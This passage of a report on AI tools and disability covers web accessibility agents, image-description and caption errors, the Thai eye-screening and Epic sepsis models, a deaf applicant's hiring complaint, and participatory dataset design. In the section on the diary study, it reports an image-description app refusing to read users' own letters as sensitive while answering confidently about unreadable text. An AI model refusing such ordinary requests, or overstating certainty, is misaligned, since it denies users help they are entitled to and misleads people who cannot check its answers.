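Earlier studies cited by Huq and colleagues found that AI's code was slightly more accessible than code written by people. But AI could still make the web less accessible by helping people publish many more pages that nobody checks. *Accessibility in the age of AI* (Gorla, 2026) cites a yearly survey of a million home pages by the accessibility organisation WebAIM, in which the number of detected errors rose notably in 2026 after several years of gradual improvement. Gorla thinks AI probably contributed, which is plausible, but the total does not show which pages AI wrote.

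AI models can fix many of these faults once someone points them out. In one study in the review, ChatGPT corrected 37 of 39 known errors on two airlines' websites. Huq and colleagues therefore gave the agents add-on instructions, called skills, to check accessibility after building a website. They compared 24 of the original websites with new versions built by the same combinations of agent and model.

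| | No add-on | General accessibility add-on | Contrast add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score (out of 100) | 88.1 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Elements with poor contrast | 12.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Functional score (out of 100) | 97.4 | 78.4 | 94.3 |

Both add-ons improved accessibility, but the general one also broke many features. The accessibility score is only a rough guide to whether a disabled person can use a website. It is the average of the percentage of elements without a fault and the percentage of testable WCAG requirements that the website never breaks. An unlabelled "Save" button on a large website would barely lower the score, but it could prevent a blind person from saving anything.

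Three blind people also tested three pairs of the websites, with each pair built with and without the general add-on. Their separate reports add up to 38 issues without the add-on and 32 with it, a modest improvement. The automated counts did not reflect the testers' experience well. Without the add-on, the meal planner had 15 faulty elements and each tester reported between 5 and 10 issues, while the travel journal had 25 faulty elements but each tester reported only 2 or 3 issues. One likely reason is that poor contrast matters a lot to people with low vision but not to people who can't see the screen at all.

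Some of the agents' repairs created new barriers. The agents gave buttons more descriptive hidden labels, which may help people who use screen readers, but the labels no longer matched the visible text. When someone who controls a computer by voice says the words on a button, the computer may not find a button with that name. These repairs could therefore create what usability researchers call an inclusivity bug, a fault that disadvantages some groups more than others.

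### The accessiBe order

Companies sold automated accessibility repairs well before coding agents could build whole websites. One of them, accessiBe, claimed that its plug-in, accessWidget, could make any website comply with WCAG. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the plug-in had not done this for all its customers' websites. It also alleged that the company had presented reviews as independent opinions when it had paid for them or had ties to the reviewers.

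The final order requires accessiBe to pay $1 million. It also bars the company from claiming, without evidence, that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG or keep it compliant.

The order concerns advertising, so it does not show that automated tools are useless, and because it is a settlement, no court tested the allegations. But the claim was implausible anyway, because software can detect a missing description more easily than it can decide what the description should contain. If an online shop had a photograph of a jacket with no description, a tool could add "man wearing a jacket" and the page would pass a check for missing descriptions. A blind customer would still not know the jacket's colour or whether it had a zip, and could tell the shop so within minutes.

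If the tool instead described a black jacket as navy, the customer might not find out until someone sighted mentioned it. The automated repair would have replaced a barrier with an error that the customer cannot check. Testing with a blind person might not catch this error either, unless someone who could see the photograph also checked the description.

### Equal error rates, unequal harm

The effect of errors like this depends on how often they happen and how often the user misses them:

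u = e × m

Here e is the tool's error rate, m is the share of errors the user fails to notice, and u is how often the user receives an error without realising it. Suppose an app misreads 2% of food labels for blind and sighted users alike. A sighted user who also glances at the packet might miss 5% of the errors, so u is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. For a blind user who misses 60% of them, u is 1.2%, 12 times as high. A disaggregated evaluation would report a 2% error rate for both groups. To lower the blind user's u to 0.1% through accuracy alone, developers would have to cut the error rate to about 0.17%.

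The 60% figure is invented but plausible. In the 2024 study of recognition errors, participants used an app to identify 15 household products and judged whether each answer was right. The app was right about 76% of the time, and on average participants caught just under half of its errors. They could feel an object's shape and weight, but this did not help them distinguish Coke from Diet Coke. They might miss more errors in daily life, when nobody asks them to look for mistakes.

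Greater accuracy may also make people less careful. If the error rate in the example fell from 2% to 1%, but the blind user came to trust the app and missed 90% of its errors, the rate of unnoticed errors would fall only from 1.2% to 0.9%.

The American Foundation for the Blind survey asked participants whether an AI tool had ever made a mistake that hurt them or made their lives harder. These are the results for people who used each tool.

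| Tool and users | Reported a harmful mistake |
|---|---|
| Image descriptions: blind and low-vision | 61 of 290 (21%) |
| Image descriptions: sighted, with other disabilities | 14 of 168 (8%) |
| Image descriptions: non-disabled | 15 of 164 (9%) |
| Captions: deaf and hard of hearing | 13 of 54 (24%) |
| Captions: hearing, with other disabilities | 57 of 473 (12%) |
| Captions: non-disabled | 14 of 315 (4%) |

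(Hanuschock and Silverman give 15% for hearing people with other disabilities, but their counts work out at 12%.)

Some of these mistakes could have had serious consequences. One person asked an AI tool to read the directions on a tube of skin medication and got the answer "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". They noticed the error because it was absurd, but they might well have missed a wrong dose on a bottle of tablets. Another person got the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony from captions.

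The figures are weak evidence that people who cannot check an output suffer more from its errors. About 51% of the blind and low-vision users relied on image descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. For captions, it was 54% of deaf and hard-of-hearing users and 20% of hearing users. Someone who uses a tool every day has at least seven times as many chances to encounter a harmful mistake as someone who uses it less than once a week. The gap in reported harm could therefore come entirely from heavier use.

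However, people can report only the mistakes they eventually discover, so the survey leaves out errors that users never notice. The estimate for deaf and hard-of-hearing people is also imprecise. It rests on only 54 users, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 15% to 37%.

Noticing an error does not always solve the problem. A deaf person may realise that a caption is nonsense and still not know what the speaker said, so a caption error can harm them even when m is zero.

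### What the tools make possible

Despite these errors, image descriptions are valuable to many blind people. In the survey, 79% of blind and low-vision participants used them, and 93% of those people used them to read text. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week diary study in which 20 blind and low-vision people used an app that described photographs and answered questions about them. One participant, a Paralympic athlete, used it to check on her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill. Another used it to keep track of boxes while preparing to move house.

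Disabled users were also more likely than non-disabled users to call image descriptions mostly accurate (59% compared with 52%), possibly because blind people miss the errors. Silverman and colleagues favour this explanation because the pattern was reversed for captions, which 50% of disabled users and 59% of non-disabled users called mostly accurate. They suggest that disabled people can detect errors more easily in captions than in image descriptions.

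The caption ratings, however, are weak evidence for that suggestion. Only 54 of the 527 disabled caption users were deaf or hard of hearing, so the lower ratings came mostly from people who could hear the speech and compare it with the text. The higher ratings for image descriptions may also have other causes. Blind people used the tools more for reading text than sighted people did, and they may have been comparing a description with having no information.

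The alternative to AI is often asking another person, who may not be available and will see whatever is in the picture. About 60% of image description users said they would rather have AI than a human read sensitive material, provided the tool did not save or share the images. Among disabled users, this fell to 17% if the tool would share the images with a technology company. Many people would therefore accept some risk of error for privacy, but far fewer would if the tool shared their images.

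### Confident answers from poor photographs

The diary study also showed that accuracy can fall when people ask for details. The app used GPT-4o, and about 92% of its first descriptions contained no invented content. Participants then asked 549 questions that a sighted person could have answered from the photograph. The app got 122 of them (22%) wholly or partly wrong. For questions about text and graphics, the figure was 35%, and the mistakes were often subtle, such as the wrong cooking time or a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

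Participants still trusted the app fairly well, rating it 3.76 out of 5 on average. Low ratings usually came when they could check the answer. One man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese. The app told him there was none, but a friend nearby could see the mould.

The app sometimes declined to answer, but often for the wrong reason. It refused to read some text that it classified as sensitive, yet gave confident answers about text too blurred to read. Refusing to read someone their own letter protects nobody, and the person may then have to show it to a stranger. The study collected its data in late 2024, and newer models probably make fewer of these errors. Fewer errors could also lead people to trust the ones that remain, since participants already trusted this app more than participants in the team's earlier study had trusted an older one.

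Standard tests may have concealed the problem. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes work by researchers in Copenhagen and Edinburgh, who found that most tests used clear photographs taken by sighted people. Such tests could show whether a model recognised an object, but rarely whether it would decline to answer when a picture was too poor to use. The researchers developed a questionnaire with blind and visually impaired people and used the responses to design new tests, including some questions that could not be answered from the pictures.

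The 13 models they tested often answered without signalling doubt. "The most difficult questions receive the most confident answers," said Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers. Most models struggled to read braille from a photograph, and they were better at recognising everyday objects than the equipment that many blind people use. One would expect these kinds of weaknesses if developers had mostly sighted users in mind, although braille is also hard to read from a photograph because the dots are so small.

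Other researchers now treat false confidence as a distinct type of failure. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark of visual assistance for blind people, has separate categories for guesses stated as fact and for definite answers based on blurred or ambiguous images. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, recommends that an assistant tell the user when an image is too dark or blurred and refer them to a human for tasks it cannot do.

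But a model that refuses too often is not much use either. *CoMet* (2026), which presents a method for estimating a model's uncertainty, gives the example of a medicine label. A confident mistake could lead someone to take the wrong dose, while a needless refusal could keep them from instructions that were perfectly legible. In simplified form, a tool should answer only if

p < R / W

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, R is the cost of a refusal and W is the cost of a wrong answer. If a wrong dose is 1,000 times as bad as having to retake the photograph, the tool should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 0.1%. If a wrong answer about the colour of a shirt is only five times as bad, an answer with up to a 20% chance of being wrong is still worth giving.

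Engineers can estimate p by testing the model, but R and W depend on the user's situation. Retaking a photograph is a minor nuisance at home and much harder while boarding a plane. Asking blind people about these burdens would help developers set the threshold, even if it did not make the model more accurate. A refusal is also less of a burden when the user knows what to do next. The app in the 2024 study replied "Don't know" when its confidence was low, and participants usually responded sensibly, most often by turning the object to show the camera another side.

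### Making errors easier to catch

Blind people check AI tools by testing them on something they already know, using another sense, asking a sighted person or trying a second app, as *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) describes. These checks take time, and when two apps disagree, the user may still not know which is right. Some people blame their own photograph when the model is wrong. Researchers have tried to explain models' answers with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most, but *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) points out that blind people can't see them.

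Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tried to make comparing several apps quicker. Their system generates three descriptions of an image from each of three models, then summarises where the nine descriptions agree and disagree. For example, it might report that most describe a table top as marble but a few as glass or wood. Fifteen blind and low-vision people looked for unreliable claims about nine images. Each person had a single description for three images, a plain list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the new system for the rest.

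| | Single description | List of nine | Summary of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Incorrect claims caught, in total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

When participants had only one description, they often judged it by its tone or level of detail. One participant considered a description very reliable because it avoided words like "perhaps", although the image was among those whose descriptions had the most factual errors. When participants had several descriptions, they looked for inconsistencies. They caught far more mistakes, and a smaller share of their suspicions were unfounded. Fourteen of the 15 preferred seeing the differences to having a single description.

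The improvement would probably be smaller in everyday use. Chen and colleagues chose images that were likely to produce disagreement and told participants to look for unreliable claims. Nine descriptions also contain more mistakes to find than one. The method depends on the models making different mistakes. If all three misread a dose the same way, the summary will present the error as a point of agreement, and the user will have more reason to believe it.

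## Clinics and hiring: leaving out frontline experts and the people assessed

Patients and job applicants often can't choose the software used to assess them or try again when it makes a mistake, because a hospital or an employer chose it and someone else operates it. A blind person misled by an image description, by contrast, usually chose the app and can take another photograph. Developers of clinical and hiring software may also lack knowledge they need, such as how dark an examination room is or what a doctor has already noticed by the time an alert appears, and a system can score well in development without it.

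### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't caught early. When Google began testing a screening system in Thailand in 2018, the country had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to 10 weeks, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google's software could return a result in less than 10 minutes and identified signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy.

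Medical experts, including several from ophthalmology departments in Bangkok, had helped to test the software. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) compared it with human graders, using specialists' grades as the correct answers. They used only gradable images, those clear enough to judge. That makes sense for comparing software and human grades of the same picture, but it left out the pictures that later caused the most trouble.

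For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) visited 11 clinics over eight months to study how nurses used the software, watching screenings and interviewing staff. Most nurses felt able to recognise a diseased retina but not to judge how serious the damage was, and some hoped to learn from the software. Several also hoped its results would support their readings when doctors dismissed them ("They don't believe us," one said).

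Google's software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any picture below a certain quality, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the rejection rate in Thailand at 8% to 39%, a range that probably reflects differences between clinics. The share of patients affected could be higher than the share of images. If a nurse takes one picture of each eye and the software rejects 20% of pictures, between 20% and 40% of patients will have at least one rejected, depending on how often both of a patient's pictures fail.

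If the system rejected a patient's picture, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The image description apps had the opposite fault of answering confidently from blurred photographs. A strict threshold is easier to defend when a wrong answer could lead to someone losing their sight. But the extra trip was hard for patients who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work, and the nurses sometimes believed that the rejected picture showed a healthy eye.

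The software also had to upload each image over the internet, and several clinics had poor connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only 10 in the first two hours.

The nurses worked around these problems by retaking pictures or trying to edit them until the software accepted them, which sometimes wasted time. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses also discouraged patients from joining the study, because an immediate referral could mean a long and costly trip. A study that measured only accuracy would have missed this, since those patients would not have been in it.

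Nurses could have predicted much of the trouble before the first screening, because they already dealt with dim rooms, slow internet and patients for whom a second trip was difficult. An engineer could probably have learned this by spending a morning in one of the clinics. But the nurses could not have known how many images the software would reject, because that depended on a threshold Google had chosen. It also took real use to discover that patients didn't much care whether a person or a computer read their images.

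During the study, Google's researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside each patient's medical records, and patients travelled only if they needed to (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This was kinder to patients but used the specialists' time, which was scarce in Thailand.

The software detected sight-threatening diabetic eye disease at least as well as specialists did. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The software caught 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease, while the regional specialists who checked the same images caught 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the patients without it. The failures in the clinics came from the image quality threshold, the internet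 connection and the rules for referral. The nurses knew what was needed to photograph eyes at a busy clinic, but their expertise reached the project late.

The benefit to patients is less certain. In their comment on the trial, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), Yuan and Lee call advantages such as better attendance at referrals "implied but unproven" and point out that some patients might be unable to get specialist care after a referral. A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* (2023), describes the need for a good internet connection as impractical. It also notes that Google funded all of its own published work in Thailand and India.

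Google has since licensed the model to partners in both countries, and says they aim to provide 6 million screenings over 10 years, free to patients. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) covers a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000. The software detected 97.0% of severe or worse cases and graded the rest as moderate, so it passed none of them as healthy.

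### Predicting sepsis that doctors have already noticed

The Epic Sepsis Model had a more basic fault, in what its developers trained it to predict. Sepsis occurs when the body's extreme response to an infection damages its organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic Systems supplies software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released the model, which calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

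In 2021 a University of Michigan team published a test of the model on about 38,000 stays at the university's own hospital. Such models are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team found 0.63, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

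Of every 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in about 181, and only 22 of those involved sepsis. It therefore missed two-thirds of the cases, and about 88% of the patients it flagged did not have the condition. Only about 5 stays per 1,000 involved a patient with sepsis whom the model flagged and doctors had not promptly given antibiotics.

Karandeep Singh, a doctor on the Michigan team, traced the gap between the two AUROCs to Epic's labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, although hospitals and departments bill for it differently. It had also set the start of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The first model used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could score well by assigning high risk to patients whose doctors already suspected an infection, when an alert was of little use. When Singh's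 team removed the risk scores that came after a clinician had acted, most of the model's apparent predictive ability disappeared.

Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis. The two sides had defined sepsis differently, just as researchers disagree about whether a correct transcript should include a stutter. But a nurse or doctor would probably have objected to Epic's definition, because an order for antibiotics means someone on the ward is already worried. A specialist in medical billing could have warned Epic about the codes. Epic may have consulted such people and used the codes anyway, since they are easy to collect from many hospitals.

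Other faults were harder to foresee. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A doctor might have guessed that the model would do worse at these hospitals, but measuring how much worse required testing it at several hospitals.

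Epic released a new version in 2022 that addressed the earlier criticisms and let each hospital fine-tune the model on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the health systems, they chose an alert threshold for each one that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

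| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old one's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 in the same test. But thresholds varied so much between hospitals that one can't safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

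The last row matters because the model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless blood count results are ready, and the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught from 60% to about 42% at Michigan (0.60 × 0.699) and 54% at Emory. Doctors may have recognised many of these patients without help. Even so, an emergency department nurse could have told Epic how often blood results take more than an hour.

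Researchers can also score a model in a way that doesn't match what staff experience. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version on 31,951 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but fell to 0.62 when they judged every score separately. The lower figure is closer to a nurse's view, because a nurse sees the scores as they arrive and can't know which will be the highest. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.72 and 0.83 over the whole stay.

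Hospitals can reduce alerts by silencing repeats for eight hours, but this does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. The study did not try to measure whether the new model saves lives, which remains unclear. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

### How much clinicians' involvement helps

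The sepsis model's improvement can't be credited to clinicians' involvement alone. Singh and other doctors helped expose the first version's faults, but Epic also changed the type of model and added local fine-tuning. Google's trial in Thai clinics didn't compare the original system with one that nurses had helped design, so it can't show how much their help would have mattered.

Recent research on medical AI supports testing under realistic conditions more strongly than it supports any particular form of involvement. A review described in Science News' *Open wide and say AI, + H2O from fog and more* found that only 5% of studies evaluating language models in healthcare used real patient data. In another study, chatbots identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy in the lab, but with less than 35% accuracy when members of the public described the problem and used the answers themselves.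 Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* attributes the poor results to how the volunteers prompted the chatbots. A panel of doctors might not have noticed that problem, because doctors know which symptoms to mention.

In medical transcription, the relevant knowledge is also split among different people. Whisper has invented treatments in medical transcripts, according to Science News. The doctor who was in the room may notice an invented drug, but a colleague who reads the notes months later probably won't. Doctors and nurses could tell developers who checks the notes and how carefully. But someone would have to compare finished notes with recordings to find out how often those checks miss an error.

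After a trial in obstetric ultrasound, Wong (2024) recommends in *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* that medical AI be deployed early so that users' feedback can shape the model. Early deployment would have helped in Thailand, but it exposes patients to the faults that the feedback is supposed to find. The Thai trial reduced that risk by having a specialist check every image. A hospital can also run a model silently, recording its alerts without showing them to staff. It could then count false alarms safely, but it would not learn whether nurses would start to ignore them.

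According to *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech*, one lesson Google drew from the eye-screening project was that a medical model needs people from many disciplines, including software engineering, user experience, ethics and law. The list, as the review gives it, does not mention nurses or patients.

### A deaf applicant's video interview

Job applicants are in a weaker position than nurses, who can at least complain to the people running a trial. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint in Colorado on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. The complaint was against Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, and HireVue, which supplied Intuit's video interview platform. HR Dive reported that the complaint went to the state's civil rights division and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The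 account that follows consists of her side's allegations in the *Complaint of Discrimination*.

D.K. began working for Intuit in late 2019, answering customers' tax questions. Customers rated her highly, but she scored poorly on one measure, a software check of how closely employees followed a script. She and her manager realised that the software was misrecognising her speech and counting its own errors as departures from the script. Her supervisors said they couldn't fix the measure. Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat instead, and in 2021 promoted her to a job supporting about 400 colleagues.

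In 2024 D.K. applied to become a seasonal manager at Intuit, which asked her to complete a HireVue interview. The platform plays recorded questions and records the applicant's answers. She knew some of the audio had no subtitles, so she asked for a human captioner. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in the software, but the option was missing when she started the interview. She relied on automatic captions from her web browser, which made more mistakes, particularly with complicated words. Intuit rejected her in August. The feedback she received the next month advised her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

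The ACLU argues that HireVue's software probably scored D.K. unfairly. The ACLU says speech recognition can turn an applicant's answers into text, which a language model interprets and another system scores, so a transcription error could affect both later steps. It cites a study in which several speech recognisers got half the words wrong, on average, for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, and also argues that such software works less well for Indigenous speakers. The small test in Washington State did find more errors for Yakama speakers than for white speakers, but D.K. belongs to a different people.

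This part of the case is plausible but rests on inference. The complaint includes neither a transcript of D.K.'s answers nor a score. D.K. inferred from the feedback's return address and generic wording that HireVue's software wrote it. If a manager watched the recording and made the decision, transcript errors may not have affected it. The claim about captions is stronger because it doesn't depend on how anyone scored the interview. An applicant who is unsure what the question was is at a disadvantage with a human judge too, like the blind applicant who had to close a screen reader to take a test.

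D.K. could foresee the missing subtitles and the risk of a bad transcript, because she knew the platform and had already had trouble with similar software. She couldn't know whether transcription errors would change a score. HireVue could find out by scoring the same recorded answers twice, once from an automatic transcript and once from a human one. If deaf applicants' scores rose with the human transcript, the speech recogniser's errors would have been lowering them. An applicant can't run this test, since it requires access to the scoring system.

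Employers may not notice the problem either. When software underrated D.K.'s phone calls, a manager could see that something was wrong because her customers' ratings contradicted it. But an employer never sees how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so even a company that wanted to improve its hiring could keep using a faulty system for years. Families scored by the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have as little say over the software as job applicants do.

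If D.K.'s account is right, Intuit also had an employee who knew about the problem. D.K. had joined its accessibility team in 2023, and at the end of that tax season she told the team's chair that HireVue might exclude disabled applicants. The chair promised to look into it, but D.K. never heard of any action. She had no power to stop Intuit from using the platform, and a year later she had to take the interview herself.

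## How participatory design works

D.K. warned Intuit's accessibility team about the interview platform, but nobody had to act on the warning. Participatory design is meant to prevent this by letting end-users and affected groups share in the decisions as well as provide information. Their share can range from almost none to full control, and it can change between stages of a project.

### Origins in Scandinavian workplaces

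Participatory design began with trade unions. In the early 1970s, Norwegian employers were bringing in computers to plan and monitor work, and the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union wanted its members to understand the systems well enough to bargain over them. Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist, helped factory workers study the systems and draw up their own demands. In 1975 the national union and employers' federations signed an agreement that gave employees the right to information about new computer systems and the right to elect representatives to deal with them. Similar projects followed in Sweden and Denmark.

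A right to object is of limited use if vendors design every available system for managers. So in the UTOPIA project of 1981 to 1985, Nordic graphic workers and researchers designed their own tools for laying out newspaper pages. They built mock-ups from cheap materials such as plywood and paper, and typographers used these to act out their work before anyone wrote the software.

Those workers belonged to unions that employers had to negotiate with. People who use speech recognition rarely know one another, and a company that ignores their advice risks little more than bad publicity and a few lost customers.

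### Degrees of participation

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) presents a framework for judging how much say a project gives people. Its four modes are consult, include, collaborate and own. Suppose a company has to decide how long its voice assistant should wait during a silence. If it consults people who stutter, it asks them about the current wait and then picks a new one itself. If it includes them, they might choose among settings that the engineers have prepared. If it collaborates, or co-designs, with them, they work out the settings together. People who stutter would own the decision if they could set the wait themselves, or stop the release of an assistant that kept interrupting them.

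The researchers applied the framework to 80 papers on participatory AI and found that most projects were consultative, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Consultation can be enough when developers are unaware of a fault but willing to fix it. Apple consulted people who stutter through a survey, and its researchers later found settings that greatly reduced interruptions. But Partnership on AI notes that companies often invite participation only at the end of development, through user-experience researchers who may have no power to change the model. By then a team can still adjust the interface, but it is unlikely to collect new training data.

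The table shows what a project would have to hand over at each stage for participation to go beyond consultation.

| Stage | What participants decide | What developers must be ready to change |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and paying people | Whether the terms are fair and who is missing | The budget and the entry requirements |
| Running sessions | How they communicate and when they stop | The format, pace and tools |
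| Framing the problem | Which problem matters and what would solve it | The goal, or whether to go ahead |
| Prototyping | What works and what to try next | The data and labels as well as the interface |
| Resolving disagreements | How to choose when they want different things | Who has the last word |
| Recording decisions | Whether the record is accurate | Their freedom to drop a suggestion without explanation |
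| Returning after launch | Whether the result is acceptable and whether to withdraw their data | The released product and later uses of the data |

### Finding and paying the speakers

StammerTalk, an online community of Chinese-speaking people who stutter, went through all these stages when it built a speech dataset. It began as a podcast in 2020 and now has hundreds of members in its group on the messaging app WeChat. It has a core team of three volunteers but no budget, staff or legal status. *I Want to Publicize My Stutter* (Li and Wu, 2024) describes how the project began in December 2022 with a WeChat conversation between the core team and one of the two researchers. Li and Wu work at AImpower.org, a US non-profit that Wu founded, and one of them has personal ties to StammerTalk's organisers, so their account is detailed but not independent.

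StammerTalk advertised for volunteers on WeChat in January 2023, and more than 40 people signed up within days. A second call in July brought in about 30 more. Anyone who identified as a person who stutters could take part, however mild or severe their stutter. Many projects screen their speakers, which can exclude people who hide a stutter by swapping words. StammerTalk still missed some people: of the 55 contributors who later answered a survey, 48 were under 35, and 46 had already had therapy, joined a support group or had other contact with stuttering organisations.

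Each contributor received 100 yuan (about $14) and a small gift for an hour's session. Partnership on AI argues that participation is labour and that projects should offer to pay for it. By that standard $14 is a modest fee. The two volunteers who ran the sessions earned nothing, and one, Rong Gong, used his own money to pay contributors. Money was among the least important reasons for taking part for 29 of the 55 survey respondents, but among the most important for 19. All 55 had accepted the fee, so the survey can't show how many people stayed away because of it. AImpower.org has since offered £35 for a similar hour in English, according to STAMMA's *Company seeks stammering samples to train AI*.

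### Making the sessions accessible

Gong, who works in speech technology in Austria, and Lezhi Wang, a data scientist in the United States, both stutter. They ran every session by video call during their evenings and weekends. After a short introduction, they talked with each contributor for about half an hour, then asked them to read 200 voice commands aloud.

Contributors often relaxed when they realised the interviewer stuttered too. Wang could tell which words a person found difficult and switched to easier topics when someone was nervous. Gong said he was "a bit rigid" at first and changed how he asked questions after feedback.

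But relaxed people stuttered less, which was a problem for a dataset of stuttered speech. The interviewers sometimes asked contributors to stutter on purpose, and Wang put some under mild pressure with questions like those in a job interview. Of the 49 people who answered a question about difficulties, 17 said stuttering deliberately was hard. Outside researchers would have faced the same conflict between comfort and useful data, though they might have been worse at judging how far to push contributors. Deliberate stutters may also sound different from involuntary ones, which would make the dataset somewhat less authentic.

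Recording conversations was probably a good decision. *Towards Fair and Inclusive Speech Recognition for Stuttering* (Li and Wu, 2024) reports that people stuttered 15.8 times a minute in conversation and 8.1 times a minute while reading commands. In many speech collections, people read prompts alone, although most people who stutter don't stutter when they are by themselves. A speech-language pathologist could also have pointed this out, but StammerTalk's organisers already knew it from experience.

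The finished dataset has about 50 hours of speech from the 70 contributors and the two interviewers, Gong and Wang. The contributors averaged 33 minutes each, or about 38.5 hours in total. Gong and Wang must have supplied most of the remaining 11 or 12 hours, or nearly a quarter of the speech.

Of the 55 contributors surveyed, 52 were satisfied or very satisfied with the sessions, and 23 particularly enjoyed being interviewed by someone who also stutters. When asked what they had gained, 21 described a stronger sense of unity or recognition, 14 described personal growth or emotional relief, and 10 said they had learned something about stuttering. One valued being able to speak "without consciously hiding my stutter".

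Li and Wu contrast these results with the stress that disabled people have reported in data collection led by outside experts. The contrast is plausible, but the studies involved different people and tasks. Gong also invited the respondents individually and paid them to complete the survey, which asked them to rate their interviewer, so some may have been reluctant to criticise him. The survey doesn't show how long the benefits lasted.

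### Framing the problem and choosing verbatim transcripts

StammerTalk's core team decided to build a dataset to improve speech recognition before it invited any contributors. The organisers therefore owned the project, while most of the other 70 people could choose whether to take part and what to talk about, but not which problem to work on. "Community-led" is still a fair description, because the few people who made the main decisions stutter themselves.

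Perhaps the most important decision was to transcribe the speech verbatim. An earlier English dataset had replaced each stuttered word with a tag. Gong wanted StammerTalk's transcripts to represent stuttering rather than erase it, by keeping every repetition and using codes for blocks and other stutters. The organisers also hoped to make stuttering seem a normal part of speech and to challenge the assumption that speech should be fluent. Verbatim transcription made annotation slower and more difficult.

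Verbatim transcripts also have a practical advantage, since researchers can derive intended transcripts from them but not the reverse. Li and Wu used both versions to test OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, measuring character error rate, which works like word error rate but counts Chinese characters. These are the results for conversations.

| Severity of stutter | Error rate against intended transcript | Error rate against verbatim transcript |
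|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10.7% | 12.5% |
| Moderate | 13.5% | 17.4% |
| Severe | 19.5% | 31.3% |

Whisper often left out repeated words, which counted as errors only against the verbatim transcripts. Li and Wu describe all the error rates against the intended transcripts as significantly higher than Whisper's rates for the general population, but one of the two general-population rates they cite, 12.8%, is higher than the rate for mild stutters. The disadvantage for severe stutters is clearer, although the evidence comes from only seven people.

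### Prototyping

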